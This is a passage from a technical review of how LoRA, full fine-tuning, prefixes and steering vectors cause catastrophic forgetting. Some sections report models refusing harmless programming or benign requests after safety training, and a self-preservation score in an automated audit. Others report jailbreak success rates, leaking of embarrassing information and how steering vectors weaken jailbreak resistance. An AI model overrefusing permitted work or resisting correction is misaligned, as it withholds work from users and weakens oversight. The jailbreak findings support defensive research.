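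| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA retained 7.2 points more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did, but it needed all 20 billion tokens to reach the HumanEval score that full fine-tuning reached after four billion. In continued pretraining on mathematics, LoRA scored nine points lower on GSM8K and retained almost no more of the earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did.

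The largest gap in retention, 9.5 points, is hard to interpret because the rank-64 adapter also scored eight points lower than full fine-tuning on HumanEval. Rank 256 gives a cleaner comparison on the same data because it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval, at 0.498, and still forgot less. This is the best evidence in the paper that LoRA's lower forgetting isn't only a result of learning less.

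Plotting learning against forgetting can show whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. If so, its checkpoints will lie on the same curve as those of full fine-tuning, nearer the start. Biderman and colleagues drew such curves by varying the length of training, and the result differed for each dataset. On code, LoRA forgot less at any HumanEval score that both methods reached. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning reached higher GSM8K scores with no extra forgetting. In instruction tuning on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better curve. They concluded only that LoRA seems preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

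They also tested two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning on the programming exercises. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and attention dropout randomly disables parts of the attention calculation. Neither reduced forgetting at the strengths they tried, whereas the rank-256 adapter learned as much and forgot much less. They did not test a lower learning rate as a restraint.

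### Adding the learning rate to the curve

Biderman and colleagues had used a single learning rate for each condition, the one that gave the most learning. Liu and colleagues reproduced the original result this way, then plotted checkpoints from every learning rate. On GPT-2-small, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off, the opposite of what one would expect if the restriction itself were protecting the model. Full fine-tuning also had the better frontier on Llama-2-7B.

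This is less conclusive than it seems, because the Llama-2-7B test used math problems, on which Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better. The strongest case for LoRA at that size, rank 256 on programming exercises, has not yet been retested in the same way.

The advantage of full fine-tuning also depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 once with AdamW, the usual choice, and once with Muon, a newer optimizer. Each model had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when they fine-tuned it with the same optimizer used in pretraining. Fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent caused significantly more forgetting for the same amount of learning. They propose that the pretraining optimizer shapes the model's activations, and therefore which directions in weight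 space are steep, and that later updates from the same optimizer tend to follow flatter directions. In the expansion ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, matching the optimizer changes the direction of Δθ, which a developer can do without reducing the number of trained parameters.

It is not obvious why a lower learning rate should reduce forgetting, since a model that takes smaller steps can take more of them and end up just as far from the original model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of one billion weights each at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of the original model.

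Rofin and colleagues then examined individual training steps. Rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, but the reduction in loss had diminishing returns. Suppose a step of size a rotates the activations by a units and lowers the loss by 2a − a². A step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1, and a step of size ½ lowers it by 0.75. Three of the larger steps lower the loss by 3 with 3 units of rotation, while four of the smaller steps do the same with only 2. The real loss surface changes during training, but the example shows how reaching the same loss in more, smaller steps can disturb the model less.

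Other comparisons at equal learning disagree with one another. *Collaborative Parameter Learning (2026)* compared a rank-16 LoRA adapter with full fine-tuning for adding knowledge to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across four question sets, the fully fine-tuned model newly got 549 questions right and 703 wrong, while the LoRA model newly got 551 right and 705 wrong, so the adapter gave no protection against forgetting in this test. However, both methods used SGD, which was the worst optimizer for forgetting in Liu and colleagues' tests of full fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to ordinary training with AdamW.

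Liu and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning can always match LoRA may be specific to their models and tasks, since there is contrary evidence from image models. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, LoRA retained more after training on satellite pictures than full fine-tuning did, even when full fine-tuning used the lowest of four learning rates. A still lower rate might have retained more. On two further datasets, one of pets and one of textures, LoRA came within two points of full fine-tuning's accuracy and again retained far more.

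### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also forget more than full fine-tuning, and the structure of its updates offers a partial explanation. Any weight matrix equals a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction vᵢ and produces one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The directions are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values. The pieces with the largest singular values influence the layer's output most.

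In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke up weight matrices in this way before and after training. They computed the cosine similarity between each of the ten strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix and every output direction of the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a new direction an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction fell below a chosen threshold.

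The original directions together span the whole space, so an intruder dimension is a mixture of them. It combines very many of them, each with a small weight. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 to each.

Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to existing directions and almost never produced intruder dimensions among the top ten. LoRA produced them in Llama-2-7B at ranks as high as 256, though a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. A low-rank update must concentrate its whole effect in a few directions, which can become strong enough to be among the most influential in the matrix.

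Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy on every task, but LoRA did less damage to the model's predictions on a sample of its pretraining text. This rules out the simplest "learns less" explanation, that LoRA forgets less only because it fails to fit the task. Learning rates could still explain the difference, because the reported sweep varied the rate only for LoRA and used one fully fine-tuned model as the baseline. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have reached the same accuracy with less damage.

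In the same sweep, rank-8 LoRA adapters trained at high learning rates forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across the runs, the number of intruder dimensions rose with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.971. It had no significant relation to test accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the task score would not have noticed the forgetting. In the Llama-2-7B models, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

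Forgetting also varies with the scaling number α. At rank 256, a fixed α of 8 makes the multiplier α/r equal to 1/32, while the common rule α = 2r makes it 2. Adapters trained with α = 8 did as well on their tasks as those trained with α = 2r, but they forgot much more and had intruder dimensions at every rank. Chen and colleagues show that the multiplier, the rank, the starting values and the learning rate jointly set the size of an update, so α may not be a separate cause.

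*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* reports a similar exception from a comparison of LoRA with five other small-update methods. LoRA forgot the least in nine of 12 settings. In one of the other three, a low-capacity adapter on a Qwen model, it forgot the most of the six methods. The search for the best task score had picked an unusually high learning rate for LoRA in that setting. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the original matrix, often forgot more than the other methods at matched learning rates.

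To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training by multiplying its singular value by a number λ between 0 and 1. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to detect whether two questions meant the same thing, λ = 0.7 also reduced forgetting by a third, without lowering test accuracy. When they weakened an original direction of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

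That is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting and that the model hardly needs them at full strength to perform the task. It doesn't explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, which introduces no intruder dimensions but still causes more forgetting in RoBERTa. The forgetting in fully fine-tuned models must have another cause, perhaps many small changes spread over the existing directions.

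### Training on several tasks in a row

LoRA's record is mixed when developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, as they often do. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly on the first task at the start, but performance on earlier tasks then fell much faster with LoRA, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each new adapter added intruder dimensions, which accumulated over the sequence.

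*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning (2026)* reports the opposite for BERT, a closely related model. Over five repetitions, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned models were more accurate at the end of the task sequence, averaging 64.5% against LoRA's 59.5%.

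Those figures imply that the fully fine-tuned models learned the tasks much better than the LoRA models did. The paper reports forgetting for three earlier tasks. If the final average covers those three and the task trained last, the fully fine-tuned models averaged about 79% right after training on each task and the LoRA models about 60%, so the LoRA models had much less performance to lose. Shuttleworth and colleagues started from equal performance, which makes theirs the fairer test of retention, though merging each adapter into the weights may have worsened LoRA's results. A developer who keeps a separate adapter for each task and loads only the one needed avoids accumulating these changes in the weights.

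Full fine-tuning can also teach a model several tasks in sequence without much loss. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions and then on using software tools. When they chose settings only to maximize the tool-use score, the model reached 64.26% on tool use but lost most of what it had learned in chemistry and some of its general ability. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches in the second stage, it learned both tasks and kept its general abilities.

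### Safety training of reasoning models

When a model is trained to reason at length and then to refuse harmful requests, the second stage often damages its reasoning. Researchers call this the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested whether a low-rank update could avoid it.

They trained three open reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes over the data. LoRA ran for ten, at rank 1 and only on the MLP layers, which transform each token's representation separately. After every pass they measured safety on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming problems, averaging eight attempts at each question.

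Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning lowered reasoning scores, while LoRA left them close to the original models' scores. Under LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming, the eight-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at mathematics, and the seven-billion-parameter model improved. Ranks above 1 did no better than rank 1. For the largest model, it was often enough to put adapters on one of the three MLP matrices in each of 16 middle layers, out of 48 layers in total.

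Xue and Mirzasoleiman had expected this because other researchers had found that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. Full fine-tuning used far more room than that. In most layers of the largest model, its update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. (Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared, so it counts directions in proportion to their strength.)

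They support the argument with a theorem about a simplified linear model, in which the old and new tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. The new task's data also contain a little noise along the old task's directions. While learning the new task, the model can lower its loss slightly by no longer responding to that noise, and this erases the weights that the old task relied on. Full fine-tuning, run until it converges, erases all of them. A LoRA adapter uses its rank first on the new task, and only spare rank goes into erasing the old one. If the new task needs rank r_new and the old weights have stable rank D, the loss on the old task is at most

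C × (r − r_new)/D

plus a term that shrinks to zero as the noise does, where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely. One spare rank can cost less than 1% of C when D is 118.5, but up to 83% when D is 1.2. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be protected is complex.

However, much of the contrast in the theorem comes from training to convergence. In the same model, gradient descent learns the new task at a rate proportional to the square of that task's signal and erases the old one at a rate proportional to the square of the noise. If the noise is a tenth of the signal, erasing is a hundred times slower. By the time full fine-tuning removed 99% of the error in its weights for the new task, the weights for the old task would have shrunk by less than 5%. Stopping early would therefore protect the old task almost as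 well as a rank limit.

The experiments leave a similar doubt because they used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the shared rate may have been relatively high for full fine-tuning. The plots include results from every pass over the data, so they show the effect of stopping full fine-tuning early, but not of training it at a lower rate.

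Some of the apparent loss in reasoning may also have come from refusals. Every training example had the model think "I should not answer this question!" and then refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused programming problems too, unless the test software started the answer for them. A model that refuses a harmless problem scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it. Refusing too broadly and losing the ability both hurt users, but they are different faults, and the first is probably easier to repair.

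LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and usefulness when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with no special training in reasoning. They attribute this to instruction-following being a simpler ability than reasoning, with a lower stable rank, as the theorem would predict. But the model was also much smaller than the others, and they did not directly measure the stable rank of instruction-following or reasoning.

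### Distance from the starting model as a rival explanation

If the number of trained parameters does not determine forgetting, the distance that the model's behaviour moves might. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. They average over the original model's answers,

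KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original model. This reverses the direction of the usual penalty in RLHF, and weighs most heavily the answers that the original model would have given and the new one no longer does.

"RL's Razor" first compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, with no KL penalty. The paper trains dozens of models with different settings and compares each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining performance on others. Reinforcement learning improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

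An experiment with a small image classifier tested what predicted forgetting. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many ways of answering were equally good. The network was then trained further on the digits and tested on how much it had forgotten about clothing. A curve fitted to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for reinforcement learning and supervised training alike. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

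Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. For example, a model might give one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correctness alone can raise the two correct answers to 80% and 20%, preserving their ratio. The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is then ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. If a worked example instead teaches the model always to give the rarer correct answer, it also scores perfectly, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy with the lowest KL divergence from the original.

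Two further experiments supported KL divergence, rather than any other feature of reinforcement learning, as the explanation for forgetting. In the digit experiment, the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers could be calculated, and supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The experiment on science questions separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of penalizing wrong ones. An on-policy method that only reinforced correct answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and an offline method that penalized wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

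Later results weaken both parts of the explanation. *Retaining by Doing (2025)* also found that reinforcement learning changed models less and made them forget less, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. That corresponds to a linear fit explaining about 27% of the variation, and some models with larger divergences forgot less. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so the correlation may be low partly because of noise.

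Joshi and colleagues challenged the claim that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. In a published case, supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had caused severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning had not. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, supervised fine-tuning matched the reinforcement-learning score with essentially no forgetting. They also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model with access to the worked answer guides the model's own attempts. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, supervised fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation. Self-distillation tolerated a wider range of settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting when they tuned it only for the new task.

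These findings are compatible with KL divergence playing a role, since a lower learning rate probably reduces divergence too. But they conflict with the original comparison, in which Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the training settings and still found supervised fine-tuning clearly worse. The two groups mostly used different models, and Joshi and colleagues emphasized combining low learning rates with small batches, but neither difference has been shown to explain the disagreement.

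*RL's Razor* does not test how rank affects forgetting in low-rank adapters, because every method that Shenfeld and colleagues examined changed the weights at full rank. When Biderman and colleagues drew 50 solutions to each programming problem, full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct programs than the original model, and LoRA fell in between. By this measure, LoRA stayed closer to the original model. That fits the idea that LoRA forgets less because it moves the model less, but only a comparison at equal KL divergence could establish it.

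Developers can also limit the divergence directly. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning (2025)* found severe forgetting under standard LoRA training, but adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 reduced it and slightly improved learning on the new task. Combining that penalty with replay, which mixes general text resembling the pretraining data into the fine-tuning data, cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average while the model learned the new task just as well. With β = 0.01 and replay, forgetting almost disappeared, but the model learned the new task slightly less well.

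## Abilities lost under prefixes and steering vectors

Prefixes and steering vectors can remove much of a model's skill at other languages, its tool use or its resistance to manipulation, even though they are often much smaller than a typical LoRA adapter. Early studies of prefixes suggested that small updates do less damage, but later work found these losses.

### Prefixes on unfamiliar material

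The first evidence came from tests on topics absent from the training data. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained GPT-2 to turn tables of facts into sentences. The training data covered nine categories, such as monuments, and the test data included five new ones. The paper compared prefixes with full fine-tuning, fine-tuning only the top two layers, and an older kind of adapter that adds small layers to a frozen model. The scores below are for GPT-2 Medium and measure overlap with human-written sentences on a scale of 0 to 100.

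| Update | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| Top two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| Inserted layers, 3% of parameters | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| Inserted layers, 0.1% of parameters | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Prefix, 0.1% of parameters | 62.9 | 45.6 |

Freezing the original weights seems to have mattered more than keeping the update small. The larger set of inserted layers did best on new topics, while training only the top two layers changed fewer weights than full fine-tuning but did worse. The prefix's lead on new topics shrank from 17.9 points to 4.6 with GPT-2 Large. Li and Liang left the reason for the advantage an open question.

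In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) compared full fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which trains only vectors at the input. They trained the language model T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on questions from other sources. The two methods learned the original task about equally well, with prompt tuning scoring 94.8 and full fine-tuning 94.9. On questions about school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 12.5 points higher. On the other five datasets, it scored higher on three and lower on two, averaging 0.1 points below full fine-tuning.

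The claim that prompt tuning is generally robust depends heavily on one dataset. In a second test, on recognizing paraphrases, prompt tuning led full fine-tuning by 3.2 points in accuracy when the model was trained on questions and tested on news sentences, but had almost no lead in the opposite direction. The learning rate is also a concern, because in their main comparison Lester and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at the T5 library's default rate and tuned only the batch size.

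These tests measure forgetting only indirectly. A model can fail on a new topic because it has lost knowledge or because it has learned the task in a way that works only on the training topics.

### Losing a language

Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether a multilingual model could still write in other languages after training in English. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, they trained mT5 to summarize English how-to guides, then gave it guides in other languages. The model was supposed to summarize each guide in the guide's language, but it often drifted into English.

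At the largest size, 13 billion parameters, the prompt-tuned model wrote in Russian 84.4% of the time when given Russian guides, compared with 57.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. For Thai, the summaries scored 37.4 with prompt tuning and 30.1 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also caused forgetting quickly. By the first saved checkpoint, after 5,000 of 100,000 steps, more than 60% of the characters in the fully fine-tuned model's output for Russian and Thai guides were ASCII, which mostly means English.

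Prompt tuning caused forgetting too, and longer training produced more unwanted English. Model size mattered more than the choice of method. The smallest prompt-tuned model, with 300 million parameters, wrote in Russian only 10.1% of the time.

Vu and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt, which changes the size of the update but not its type. In Thai, with the largest model, increasing the prompt from one trained vector to ten improved the summaries by 4.8 points but made the model less likely to write in Thai. Increasing it to 100 made the summaries worse and Thai output even less likely. This is good evidence that, within one method, more capacity can lead to more forgetting.

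The comparison with full fine-tuning is weaker. The prompt-tuned models scored far lower on the English summaries that both sets of models were trained on, so they had learned less. They had also received another 100,000 steps of general training on text in all the languages, which could have helped them stay in the right language. The fully fine-tuned models apparently had no equivalent training.

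Results also varied by language. In Hindi, prompt tuning scored lower than full fine-tuning (17.9 versus 23.1) because some prompt-tuning runs produced many summaries entirely in English. With both methods, replacing 1% of the training data with unlabelled multilingual text made the models more likely to answer in the right language in every condition.

### What later work found about prefixes

Prefixes learned many tasks poorly, which complicates any claim that they preserve more of a model's abilities. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, prefix tuning on LLaMA-7B averaged 64.6% on commonsense questions, about ten points below LoRA. Prefix tuning also scored more than 15 points below their learned intervention on activations, despite having slightly more trainable parameters. On arithmetic, prefixes averaged 35.0%, the learned intervention 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. The prefix and LoRA scores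 came from earlier papers, and none of these figures measures forgetting.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a partial explanation. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Showing it some tosses narrows its estimate towards a single value. The new task uses one of two coins, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails. No sequence of tosses can restrict the model's estimate to exactly those two biases, because tosses produce a probability distribution with one peak and the task needs two. Trained prefixes improved predictions but could not adapt the model optimally, while changing the weights allowed more flexibility.

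*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that prompt tuning and P-tuning, a related method, more often worsened safety and fairness in instruction-following models than LoRA and IA³ did, although prompt-based methods mostly draw on what the model already knows. LoRA and IA³, which trains vectors to rescale activations, generally preserved or even improved both. IA³ usually trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, so the ranking does not simply follow the number of parameters. The results also varied by starting model, with Mistral and Gemma notably vulnerable, while LLaMA held up better on safety and Qwen on fairness.

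### How a frozen model can lose an ability

Prefixes and steering vectors change a model's activations, and so its behaviour, without changing its weights. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. Adding a prefix changes that output from o to

(1 − λ)o + λp

where p is the information contributed by the prefix and λ is the share of attention it takes. If every position attracted equal attention, ten prefix vectors before 90 real tokens would take a share of 10%, and before 990 tokens they would take 1%. Training can make the share much larger by producing vectors that attract more attention.

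Researchers have disagreed about whether a prefix can change a model's attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues concluded earlier that a prefix can only bias an attention layer's output and cannot change its attention pattern. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes did change the pattern significantly, and that longer prefixes changed it more. The two findings may be compatible. Within one layer, a prefix leaves the relative attention weights of the real tokens unchanged if their inputs are unchanged, but it changes the inputs to every later layer.

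A steering vector acts more directly, shifting the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to its purpose. Suppose a model's internal scores favour a Thai answer over an English one by 2, which gives Thai a probability of 88%. If a vector trained on English summaries also adds 3 to the score for English, the probability of Thai falls to 27%. The model can still write Thai because its weights are unchanged, but it would usually answer in English.

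### Reversible and stored losses

Removing a prefix or steering vector restores the original model exactly, as does removing a separate LoRA adapter. Developers often merge a LoRA adapter into the weights instead, which avoids extra computation at runtime but makes any forgetting part of the merged weights. A developer who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover the original weights, apart from rounding errors, but the merged weights alone are not enough to recover them. A steering vector can also be merged into the model, since adding a fixed vector at a layer is equivalent to changing that layer's bias term.

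Even full fine-tuning is reversible if the developer keeps a copy of the original model. But that doesn't help a user who asks for a Thai summary and gets an English one while the update is active.

A separate update is useful because developers can apply it selectively. Li and Liang point out that one frozen model can process requests from many users together, each with a different prefix, and that deleting one user's prefix does not affect anyone else. If developers know which requests don't need the update, they can also send those to the original model with no loss of ability.

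### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested small updates meant to make a model safer and measured how much the updates weakened other abilities. They used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Most were stories about AI characters who behaved well, and some showed an assistant advising people on difficult choices. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

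They trained two kinds of update on these documents to predict the next token. One was a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the attention output matrices of eight layers, with 212,992 parameters. The other, which they call a ReLU steer, had 163,872 parameters and acted at all 32 layers. It changes the activation h to

h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

where training sets w, b and v separately for each layer. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, it can switch itself off: when w·h + b is negative, it adds nothing. Lowet and Kurzeja chose a learning rate for each kind of update with a 16-trial search.

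Training on any synthetic text can change a model's style and habits, so they also trained both kinds of update on a control set. Those documents came from an invented handbook on careful work and dealt with matters such as gardening and travel, with no ethical content. Subtracting the control update from the constitution update gave a "difference" update, meant to keep the ethical content and remove the shared effects of the training format. For LoRA, the subtraction produces an adapter of rank 8:

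W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

where C marks the constitution update and K the control. For the ReLU steers, they subtracted the vectors that the two steers would add to the same activation.

The updates were trained on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, then attached to its instruction-following version without further training. The comparisons were two written system prompts and a simple refusal vector, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests.

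The first row of the table gives the unmodified model's scores, and the other rows show changes from those scores in percentage points. Attack success is the average for two attacks that build up to a harmful request over many turns, so a decrease is an improvement. Results for trained updates are averages of three runs.

| Update | Attack success | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
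| None (score) | 97.1 | 73.8 | 96.2 | 45.8 | 78.3 |
| Refusal vector | −7.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Constitution, ReLU steer | −15.8 | −4.1 | −4.2 | −10.5 | −28.6 |
| Constitution, LoRA | −14.3 | −6.1 | −2.4 | −24.4 | −17.5 |
| Difference, ReLU steer | −29.7 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| Difference, LoRA | −30.1 | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| Control, ReLU steer | −3.8 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −8.4 | −33.4 |
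| Control, LoRA | −3.4 | −2.9 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −9.8 |

The difference updates protected best against long conversations, where the written prompts helped very little. On single-prompt attacks, the written prompts did about as well as the updates. But when Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages of unrelated text between the prompt and the attack, the prompts lost their effect, while updates applied at every token kept working.

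In simulated office work, the model leaked embarrassing information in 39.3% of trials without an update, and both difference updates cut this to below 3% on average. In an automated audit of six kinds of misbehaviour, the updates improved most scores. Self-preservation, which was already rare, was an exception. The constitution updates made its score one to two points worse on a ten-point scale, while the difference updates left it almost unchanged.

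These gains came with considerable losses in other abilities. The difference LoRA cut the model's coding score by nearly half, and both difference updates lowered its tool-use score by more than 13 points. The LoRA updates also reduced knowledge scores by more than the reported margins of error, although Lowet and Kurzeja describe the effect on knowledge and mathematics as little or none. The model also refused more harmless requests. Its refusal score on one test rose from 5% to about 25%, with increases of 7 to 35 points in individual runs.

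A control ReLU steer trained on documents about everyday tasks reduced tool use by 33.4 points, more than the steer trained on the constitution did, so much of the damage seems to come from the style or format of the training text. Applying the control updates in reverse, with α = −1, also made the model easier to jailbreak, which suggests that pushing the activations away from their usual values in either direction can weaken safety.

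Refusals may explain some of the lost coding score in the table, but perhaps not all of it. When Lowet and Kurzeja trained difference LoRAs directly on the instruction-following model, it often refused coding tasks. The adapters they moved over from the base model caused this less often.

The damage also depended on the kind of update. LoRA and the ReLU steers trained on a single set of documents had similar parameter counts, but LoRA hurt coding more and the steers hurt tool use more. The refusal vector, with only 2,560 numbers, did the least damage but gave much less protection against long attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test full fine-tuning, so these results cannot show whether the small updates preserved more than full fine-tuning would have.

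Because the updates are separate from the weights, a developer can change their strength, α, during use. As α rose from 0.5 to 1.25, the model resisted more attacks but answered fewer harmless requests, and the trade-off was fairly smooth. A provider could raise α for a suspicious conversation and set it to zero elsewhere. Lowet and Kurzeja did not measure coding or tool use at each strength, so it is unclear how much ability a weaker setting would preserve.

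### Steering that weakens safety

A steering vector can leave general ability almost intact and still damage behaviour close to its target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They divide specificity, the extent to which steering changes only its target, into three parts:

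- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** it keeps related behaviour that should not change, in this case refusing harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity:** it keeps that related behaviour under unusual conditions, in this case jailbreaks.

The experiments covered five steering methods on four instruction-following models with two to eight billion parameters. They excluded steering with sparse-autoencoder features, which had done worse in earlier comparisons. Each method used the strength and position that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones on validation data. In the main experiment, either the training data also included harmful requests with refusals, or the method removed the part of the vector associated with proper refusal.

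Models mostly kept their general abilities under prefixes and steering vectors. The exception was a vector trained directly on compliant answers for Qwen-2.5-7B. It cut accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 62% to 33% and made the output much less fluent. A vector computed from average activations had the same form and number of values, but lowered accuracy on that test by only three points. Parameter count therefore cannot explain the difference, which must come from the vector's direction, its length or where it is applied.

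Refusal rates for plainly harmful requests also mostly changed little, though some methods lowered them significantly, by 7 to 10 points, on the two Llama models. Every method made every model less safe under jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 55% of jailbroken requests before steering and 25% to 36% afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B started at 92% and dropped by 8 to 15 points. Leaving the harmful requests out of the training data gave similar results, so including them had done little to protect the models.

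Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the models' activations. Jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and the disguised requests produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than undisguised harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests with activations in that region will therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. Tuning the vector on known jailbreaks might reduce the problem, but Goyal and Daumé caution that the protection may not extend to new attacks.

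## Reinforcement learning with very few trainable parameters

Restricting an update is useful as a defence only if the model can still learn its task. In mathematics, where a program can check the answers, small updates usually perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters can learn as much, and training only a few hundred parameters can come close. These experiments have mostly rewarded correct final answers without measuring reward hacking, so they leave open whether restriction reduces it.

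### Rank-1 adapters

Thinking Machines trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It avoided Qwen models for this test because their pretraining included material that improves their performance at mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning added. Across all its experiments, it used LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

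On both sets of problems, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning even at rank 1, to within the noise of reinforcement learning, and it performed well over a wider range of learning rates. A larger test trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, which has about 103,000 mostly harder problems. With the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at different ranks were almost identical. Results were also similar on problems from AIME, an American school competition, that were not in the training data. Under both methods, the model's reasoning grew longer, and the model began to backtrack and check its own work.

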